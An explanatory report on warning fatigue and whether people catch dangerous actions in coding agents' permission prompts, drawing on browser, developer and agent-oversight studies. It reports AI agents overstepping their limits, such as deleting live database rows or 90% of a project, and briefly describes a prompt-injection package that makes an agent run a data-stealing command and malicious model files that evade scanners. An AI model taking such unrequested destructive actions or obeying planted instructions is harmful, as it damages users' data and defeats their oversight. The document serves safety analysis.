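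Changing a warning's appearance makes people look again, so the benefit depends on what they see. The students saw a phrase such as "Delete your photos" and knew they should refuse it. A red background would do almost nothing for a user facing a long shell command they can't read. It would help just as little if the prompt said "this may be dangerous" about every command, because that text doesn't distinguish the dangerous command from the rest. In the invented example from the first section, 55 of 100 harms would remain even if every user noticed the warning, because some users would not understand it and others would not obey it.

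### Warnings that resemble everything else

People can also habituate to a warning before they have ever seen it. Psychologists call this generalization, meaning that a weakened response to one stimulus carries over to others that look similar. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a routine notification showing their score. A single security message appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth, by which time the person had dismissed 14 notifications.

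The effect depended on how closely the message resembled the notifications. For a location permission request that looked very similar, the odds ratios in the paper imply that about 25% of people clicked through when it came first and about 46% when it came fifteenth. For a request to install a browser extension, which also looked similar, the figure rose from about 25% to 39%, though this increase was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. There was no significant increase for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros. A picture of a yellow duck was used to test for fatigue, and people responded to it no differently after 14 notifications.

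The four messages differed in content as well as appearance, so visual similarity may not be the only reason for the pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the sorting task or better at it. Still, the result is a concern for agent frameworks that use one dialog for every command, because a request to delete a database then looks almost exactly like the forty requests to list a folder before it.

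Earlier work suggests that people do miss such a change in the text. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), cited in a review by Vance and colleagues, showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut that share to a third of what it had been.

### Alarms that are usually false

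A person can also have a good reason to ignore a warning. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even a very sensitive detector often produces mostly false warnings. This happens when harmless events far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and a guardrail flags 99% of dangerous commands and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 commands, it flags about 11, only one of them dangerous. A user who assumes that a flagged command is harmless will be right about ten times out of eleven.

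In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none. In his 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss reported that response rates changed only modestly when the alarms were more critical or the main task was easier or harder.

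Matching can waste most of an alarm's value, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person who can't tell them apart answers 25, they will catch about six real dangers and miss 19. When every alarm is equally likely to be true, it makes more sense to answer all of them if a missed danger is serious enough, and none otherwise. The students also had a second task, though, so answering only some alarms may have been a reasonable way to divide their attention.

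If users respond to flags about as often as the flags are right, a less sensitive guardrail can prevent more harm. The guardrail above is right in 9% of its flags, so users who matched that rate would stop about 9% of the dangerous commands. Suppose a second guardrail catches only 80% of dangerous commands but flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. Its flags are right 44% of the time, and users who matched that rate would stop about 36% of the dangerous commands, four times as many. (These figures are invented, and 9% is well below the lowest reliability that Bliss and colleagues tested.) Changing the colour or animation of the warnings would not change how often either guardrail is right.

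### Dangers that hardly ever appear

When a tool requests permission for every command, the user has to spot the dangerous ones. Airport screeners do a similar job, checking bag after bag for a weapon that is almost never there. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people doing this kind of search miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage search, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

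Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers looking for road hazards. One cause is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" start answering too quickly. Another is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. That fits the brain activity that Kirwan and colleagues recorded as warnings were repeated.

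The effect is also hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. The only one that improved detection was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were correct, but this also produced more false alarms. An agent framework could copy this by planting fake dangerous commands among the real prompts, but users might then refuse more harmless commands too.

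*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older vigilance studies, in which people watched for brief signals, with medical screening, in which the image stays until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a careful user has time to read it. The user has much less time to read a line of output that scrolls past in a terminal.

### From students to developers

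An agent's permission prompts combine the conditions in these experiments. They look alike and rarely concern a dangerous command. They can also arrive much faster than the app store's five warnings a day, leaving people less time to recover between them. In tests with agents, covered in a later section, people catch fewer dangerous commands as a session gets longer. Habituation, matching and rarity could each explain that decline, so a toolmaker can't tell from the decline alone which of them to fix.

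The mechanisms in these studies apply to agent prompts better than the numbers do. The participants were mostly students and paid online workers, and none of them was approving shell commands, so the app store formula can't reliably predict when a developer will stop reading an agent's prompts. Expertise might help a developer spot an odd command at a glance, or it might make the developer overconfident. The app store experiment also had no group without warnings, so it measured how quickly a warning loses its effect but not how much risk it removes in total. The field data on browser warnings in the next section are a better guide to that.

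Participants in the app store experiment didn't lose any photos, either. A developer whose agent has already deleted a folder has a much stronger reason to read the next prompt, but these experiments did not test how long people keep reading prompts after a loss like that.

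## When do warnings change what people do?

Warnings can prevent most of the risky actions they interrupt if they are rare and usually correct, appear while the user can still act, offer a safe alternative, and keep the user safe by default. The best evidence comes from web browsers, whose makers can record how people respond to millions of real warnings. There is less evidence about software developers, the people most likely to see a framework's warnings, but it supports a similar conclusion.

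### Browser warnings in everyday use

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to people who shared their usage data. Each warning filled the page, and the user had to leave the site or click through to it. Malware warnings appear for sites that may infect the computer, phishing warnings for fake sites that steal passwords, and SSL warnings when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

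| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most people, and Firefox's malware warning stopped about 93%. Earlier laboratory studies had found warnings much less effective, partly because of the setting. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

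Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the types of warning. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list that Google maintains, and Akhawe and Felt call its false positive rate negligible. SSL warnings are much less reliable. A browser checks a site's identity through a digital certificate, and the check fails during an attack but also when the owner has let the certificate expire or set up the server badly. Earlier research had found that 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning, so people who clicked through were often right. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which warnings were real, so the 70% click-through rate does not show what share of attacks succeeded.

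Users clicked through Chrome's SSL warning more often than Firefox's, and accuracy doesn't explain the gap of 37 percentage points. Part of it may come from how the browsers counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. If a user turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite the warning, Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%) and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%). Chrome also let nobody past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and its figures leave out those warnings, which people were probably more likely to obey. That omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

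The number of clicks needed to get past a warning seems to matter less. Chrome's users clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one. They also clicked through SSL warnings more often, where Chrome required one click and Firefox three. The extra clicks in Firefox may therefore not explain the SSL difference. People may decide once and then click as many times as they have to.

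When an ordinary page loaded an advertisement from a site on the malware list, Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and showed the rest of the page. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, and people who trusted the site may not have believed it. Akhawe and Felt think this is why the click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week in Chrome but hardly changed in Firefox.

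Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings and Windows users 9%, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. In Chrome, however, Linux users clicked through fewer malware warnings than Windows users did, and using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise. Still, the Firefox result is a reason to doubt that developers heed warnings more than other people do.

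### Warnings that interrupt

All of these browser warnings blocked the page until the user responded. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) compared warnings that interrupt the user with one that doesn't. They invited 60 people to what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email, where they found fake messages from the researchers about the orders. Nearly everyone followed a link to a fake site, which triggered their browser's warning.

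| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, not interrupting | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The warning that did not interrupt participants was no more effective than having no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and if a participant was already typing, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once.

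Internet Explorer's interrupting warning resembled the one it showed for faulty certificates. Half of the people who saw it said they had seen it before, compared with 20% of the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." People used the browser they already had, so differences between Firefox and Internet Explorer users may explain part of the gap. Comparing the two Internet Explorer groups avoids that problem, though the smaller one had only ten people.

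Two participants closed the interrupting warning without reading it, then went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before giving up, and both thought the site was broken. Closing the window still kept them off the fake site, which Egelman and colleagues call failing safely. By contrast, Guardrails AI's "noop" setting lets output through even when it fails a check.

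### Obeying without understanding

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that even people who didn't read it would tend to make the safe choice (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*). It replaced the technical text with a short message that began "Your connection is not private". It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and the option to continue to the site a grey link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

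In an experiment, users of Chrome's test versions saw randomly assigned combinations of warning text and layout. They obeyed 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with new text in the old layout, and 58.3% of those with both new text and a new layout. After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

Rarity probably helped the Chrome SSL warning keep its effect. Most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, while the students in the app store experiment, whose adherence fell sharply within three weeks, saw about five warnings a day. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Akhawe and Felt's data also fit this explanation. Chrome users dismissed warnings for the most common SSL error 82% of the time and for expired certificates 57% of the time, and they dismissed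 the more common warning faster.

Understanding improved much less than behaviour. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. The share who chose correctly rose from 37.7% with the old text to 49.2% with the new text, about the same as guessing. When asked which data a hacker could see on a bank's website, only 18% of respondents picked bank statements with either text, and most chose "All of the above".

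A good layout can apparently get people to obey a warning without understanding it, a step that the chain in the first section treated as necessary. The experiment changed the button, the hidden link and the illustration together, so it can't show which mattered most. The people counted as obeying also include those who turned away from harmless sites, and the team did not know how many of the warnings concerned real attacks.

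Steering people towards the safe option suits website warnings because leaving a site is nearly always safe. But an agent's user has to approve most commands to get any work done. A prompt that steered everyone towards "deny" would be unusable unless it appeared only for commands that were probably dangerous.

### Advice in the developer's console

Developers see many of their warnings in the console, the text window that displays a program's output. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested such a warning in PyCrypto, a popular encryption library for Python. PyCrypto includes methods that are no longer secure, and the researchers modified it to print a message whenever a developer's code used one of them. The message identified the file and line, explained the risk, offered secure replacement code, and gave a way to turn the warning off.

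The analysis covers 53 experienced Python developers, most recruited through the code-sharing site GitHub. Each was randomly assigned the ordinary library or the modified one, and had to write code to encrypt a text and to create and store a key. The message appeared in 11 cases, and developers made their code secure in 8 (73%). The code ended up secure in only 1 of 22 comparable cases without a message.

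Another five developers quit after triggering a message. Even if all five count as failures, the success rate is 50%, far better than 1 in 22. A more serious limit is that the message appeared in only half of the 22 insecure cases in its group, because the researchers hadn't written warnings for every possible mistake. Most developers who saw the message acted on it, but they fixed only 8 of the 22 cases (about 36%).

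The conditions also favoured the warning. The message was correct every time, and the developers were seeing it for the first time. The instructions described an app whose users might be in danger, which gave the developers a reason to care about security. Gorski and colleagues left the study of habituation to a later field experiment.

The suggested replacement probably helped. Three of the eight successful solutions used the recommended code unchanged, and the other five used the recommended encryption method with a different setting. But no group received a warning without a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the warning. Better warning designs may also exist. *Listen to Developers* (2020) points out that earlier warnings for developers drew on security experts' opinions and research about ordinary users, without considering what developers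 wanted.

### The same analysis at a different time

Facebook's experience with Infer, a program that searches code for bugs, suggests that the timing of warnings matters a lot. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of delivering Infer's findings. At first, Infer checked the whole Android codebase every night, and the team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

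Facebook then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its findings as comments in code review, where colleagues discuss a change before accepting it. Developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues. The analysis and its false positive rate were the same as before.

Facebook's developers described two problems with bug reports from a nightly list. To act on a report, they had to stop their current work and remember how other code worked, which took time. The bug might also have nothing to do with their present work, or the person who introduced it might have left the company. A comment in code review reaches the person who has just written the code and still has it in mind. Speed matters for the same reason, and Infer checks a change in about 15 minutes on average.

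The company changed its practice without a control group, and the people who reported the result had built the tool. The nightly list included old bugs, while the comments mostly concerned bugs that the developer had just introduced and may have felt responsible for. A colleague was also about to read the code, which probably added some pressure. These differences make it hard to credit timing alone for the jump from almost zero to 70%, but the jump is too large to dismiss.

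Warnings that arrive after code is merged compete with more tasks for developers' attention. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) says that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that noisy, less important signals can make engineers miss a serious one.

A list of warnings can still prompt action when reading it is somebody's job. Facebook's security engineers use another analyser, Zoncolan, during code review and as a searchable collection of findings. Distefano and colleagues report that people act on more than 80% of its reports.

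### Warnings in machine-learning libraries

Some machine-learning model files can run code as soon as a program loads them, so a malicious model can take over the computer, a hazard similar to the one in the MCP dispute. Recent research on machine-learning libraries covers what developers believe and discuss, but does not measure how often they act on a warning.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models read short programs. They weren't told that the survey was about security. When a program used the Keras library with its "safe_mode" setting turned off, 83% of participants worried that the model might run malicious code. With the setting on, 15% did. But the researchers had found ways to run their own code with safe mode on, so the setting's name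 reassured people more than it should have.

Turning off the "weights_only" setting in PyTorch, another library, also lets a model run any code, but 47% of participants didn't mention that risk. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the names may partly explain the difference between the two libraries, because "safe_mode=False" contains a warning while "weights_only=False" sounds like a technical detail.

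Reading a warning carefully doesn't help if the warning is inaccurate. The Skops library lists a model's unfamiliar components and asks the user to approve them before loading it. Researchers built a malicious model for which Skops listed only an ordinary integer type, which almost anyone would approve. (Skops has since fixed this.) They also uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, which scans uploaded files. Hugging Face labelled two of the attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their file format. It also labelled some harmless models "Unsafe".

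The "trust_remote_code" setting lets a program run whatever Python code comes with a model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 36,697 collections of model files on Hugging Face that contain such code, or 1.7% of the total. The study also reviewed more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running this code involves.

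The name "trust_remote_code" is a reasonable warning, but it comes without a safe alternative. A developer who wants to use a model that requires this setting has to turn it on, rewrite the model's code or choose another model. Reading the code first would help, but it takes time and some security knowledge.

### README notes, console messages and log lines

Frameworks often deliver warnings through a README (the introductory page that comes with software), a console message or a log line. The table compares these three channels on the five conditions.

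| Condition | README note | Console message | Log line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Yes, since few people reread it | Only if normal use doesn't trigger it | Rarely, among routine entries |
| Accurate | Describes a general hazard, not the reader's case | Yes, if a specific dangerous setting triggers it | Depends on the detector |
| Well timed | Often read long before the danger arises | Yes, while the developer is writing the code | Usually read afterwards, if at all |
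| Offers a safe alternative | Can do | Can do | Seldom |
| Safe by default | No | No, unless the program also stops | No |

A README can explain a hazard at length, which helps a developer who is choosing a framework. It is much weaker as a reminder because, as with Ray, it doesn't appear when somebody makes the mistake.

Developers ignored nearly all of the issues on Infer's nightly list, even though Infer's team had sorted the list and assigned each issue to a person. A log line has most of the same weaknesses, and it isn't sorted or assigned to anyone.

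The console message is the most promising of the three. Gorski and colleagues' message did not stop the program, yet most developers who saw it fixed their code, so a warning can be useful without meeting all five conditions. But console messages suit hazards that a developer creates while writing code, such as choosing a weak encryption method. A prompt injection arrives later, in content that the finished application reads. By then the program is often running on a server, where its console output may go straight to a log file.

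A guardrail library could use this method for its own settings by printing a message when a developer leaves a check on "noop", with the line number and the code that would switch the check to "fix". The message would give the right person a safe alternative at the right time. But because "noop" is the default, it would appear in every new project and soon stop being rare. Changing the default would protect the same developers without requiring them to read a warning.

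## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for approval?

People stopped about one dangerous command in seven in the largest of three experiments, and around half of the unsafe or unwanted actions in the two smaller ones. The smaller studies made the task easier in several ways, and real work with a coding agent is probably more like the largest study.

### What the user sees

A coding agent works in a loop of proposing an action, running it and reading the result, and a permission prompt pauses the loop until the user answers. The documentation for Claude Code from Anthropic shows the prompt for a command that runs a project's tests. It contains the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test" and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can choose from four answers:

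- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again about commands that begin with "npm test".
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions instead of the user.
- No.

Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce later prompts. A user who impatiently clicks "Don't ask again" saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same code repository. The user also reads the agent's own description of the command. Anthropic's automated check ignores such descriptions so that a persuasive explanation can't affect the result.

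Claude Code normally runs a set of read-only commands without asking for approval, so most prompts concern actions that change files, run programs or use the network. It also has a plan mode, where it studies the project and proposes a plan for the user to approve or send back, and a bypass mode, which skips almost all prompts. Recent versions start in auto mode unless a user or administrator has chosen otherwise, so many new users may rarely see a permission prompt.

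### What the approval statistics mean

In March 2026, users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). By August they were accepting 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so the share they rejected had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

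A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. The overall rate also barely changes with how many dangerous commands people stop. At that same frequency, users who approve 97% of harmless commands would have an overall approval rate of 96.9% if they stopped every dangerous command and 97.0% if they stopped none. Researchers therefore have to show people dangerous commands to measure how many they catch.

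Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of prompts, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people often reject a plan because they want a different approach, which has little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

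Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can do nearly as much. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

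These figures are better evidence that people find the prompts burdensome than the approval rate is. Avoiding prompts isn't always reckless, since bypass mode can be reasonable inside a disposable container, the kind of setting for which Anthropic recommends it. Experienced users may also supervise by interrupting the agent rather than approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that they approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting an agent can save a project that is going wrong, but it can't restore a file that the agent has already deleted.

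In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

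Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

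The survey data were self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Approving an ordinary command at a glance can also be sensible, though this is harder to defend when the command involves secrets.

### One dangerous command in a long session

To test directly whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

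The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked it in 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

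The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Using both would therefore have let 110 dangerous commands through, compared with 116 for the check alone. If people and the check had failed independently, as the formula in the first section assumes, about 100 would have got through. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. A person reviewing far fewer commands might do better.

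Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's ordinary users reject, so late in a session the testers' decisions may have depended very little on what the command was. This comparison is rough because the two groups are different.

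The decline is consistent with habituation and the difficulty of spotting rare targets, but it explains only a small part of the failures. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between the early and late testers. Each person saw only one dangerous command, and people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented in the late group.

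#### How far to trust the result

The setting could have made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, and anyone who assumed the environment was disposable had little reason to protect it. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had a similar weakness. In other respects the test was easy, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew somebody was watching. It is unclear how well they could read shell commands, since Anthropic called them "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in a chart.

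Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It did not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, only a very large bias could reverse the result. If people caught dangerous commands at three times the rate when working on their own code, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half of what the check caught.

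Anthropic's other comparison used real work, where users had something to lose. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes to production systems. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

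Some reviewers may be much better than average at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic conceded in its March report that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment can't show how many people do this, because each tester faced only one dangerous command and could have caught it by luck.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. He also noted that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He was more sceptical of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection and wanted independent confirmation of them. His example was a software package with instructions for the agent to run "fetch-model-files", a routine-sounding program that steals data, before the tests.

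Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this attack. A person would probably approve the command too, since nothing in its text reveals the theft. He looked instead for a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the hierarchy of controls, this approach is called elimination.

### Do reviewers of agent-written code grow less careful?

People also review code after an agent has written it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on GitHub. Their 11,429 reviews cover about seven months, mostly in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The change was larger between the first and last tenth.

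| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same repositories, the approval rate for agents' changes rose while the rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes also did not get smaller. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues rather than slower reading.

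Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became habituated, but the code may also have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers with good reasons to trust the agents more would have approved more changes but inspected them just as closely. Instead, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

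This argument is weaker than it looks, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer may read a flawless change carefully and write nothing. The comparison with human programmers doesn't rule out this explanation, since their skills probably changed less over those months than the agents' did.

Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which would be evidence against the explanation that the code steadily improved. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two are difficult to separate. A better test would be to count the bugs that surface after approval, or to plant known bugs in agents' changes and check whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

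Even the late reviewers approved only 42% of changes outright, compared with 97% approval for permission prompts. A permission prompt interrupts unfinished work, and approving is the quickest way to resume it. Code reviewers judge finished work, and it is normal for them to comment instead of approving.

### What happened when agents damaged files

Public reports show how approval fails, but not how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then used an AI agent to label all 290 and reviewed its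 work.

They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36%). In 80 reports (28%), the user had approved actions automatically. In 31 (11%), the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A few reports belonged to both groups.

With automatic approval, users had no prompt to read, so reading more carefully would not have helped. Some people turn off a protection because it gets in the way of legitimate work. One user of the code editor Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

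Careful users can also miss dangerous actions when the approval prompt is uninformative. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. Shorter commands can reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. A familiar build command can trigger a malicious component that reads the user's private keys.

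These percentages are not failure rates, because people rarely publish a report when they read a prompt, spot the danger and click "No". The reports also don't show that prompts would have prevented the 80 cases of automatic approval, since users might have clicked "Yes" anyway.

### Why did people do better in smaller studies?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate. In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions, while a group with automated review blocked 53.9%.

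The automated review worked differently in the two studies, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's. Yan's reviewing model referred all seven unwanted actions to the users, who then approved 46% of them, whereas the check in Claude Code normally blocks the action itself. If Yan's model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped every unwanted action, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. Yan's two groups, of 34 and 44 people, differed by about six percentage points. Yan did not test this difference for statistical significance, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

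The difference between the 60% that Yan's participants caught and the 14% that Anthropic's testers caught is more interesting. In a third experiment, 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Participants with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, which puts them between the other two groups. Those with the fullest display approved 24%. The table compares the groups that used an ordinary prompt to decide on every request.

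| Experiment | People in the group | Requests per person | Dangerous or unwanted requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Varied, more than 50 for some | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |

The rarity of bad requests is an obvious possible explanation. Participants in the small studies saw a bad request every two or three prompts, so they had good reason to keep looking. Researchers could test this by mixing Yan's seven dangerous actions with several hundred harmless ones instead of 11. If rarity matters, people should catch a smaller share of the seven.

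The number of prompts may matter separately. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking more often can make a tool less safe because the reviewer tires. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If people catch 17% of the dangerous commands they review when they see few prompts and 5% when they see many, they will catch more with a tool that asks less often, as long as its prompts still include more than about 30% of the dangerous commands. Attackers could also tire reviewers on purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

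But Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous actions even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts. Fatigue and a long run of harmless commands therefore can't easily explain the gap between 17% and 60%, unless the testers brought strong habits from earlier work. Other differences probably matter too.

One difference between the studies is how they worded the actions. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers saw commands. A fair test of the wording's effect would show two groups the same actions, as shell commands for one and plain sentences for the other, with dangerous actions equally rare in both.

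The testers also had a coding task to finish, while participants in the smaller studies mostly just judged requests. With a conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 16 seconds per decision, and Yan's averaged about 8 seconds per action. Toolmakers could record how long developers take to answer real prompts. If developers typically answer within a second or two, the smaller studies are weak evidence about everyday use.

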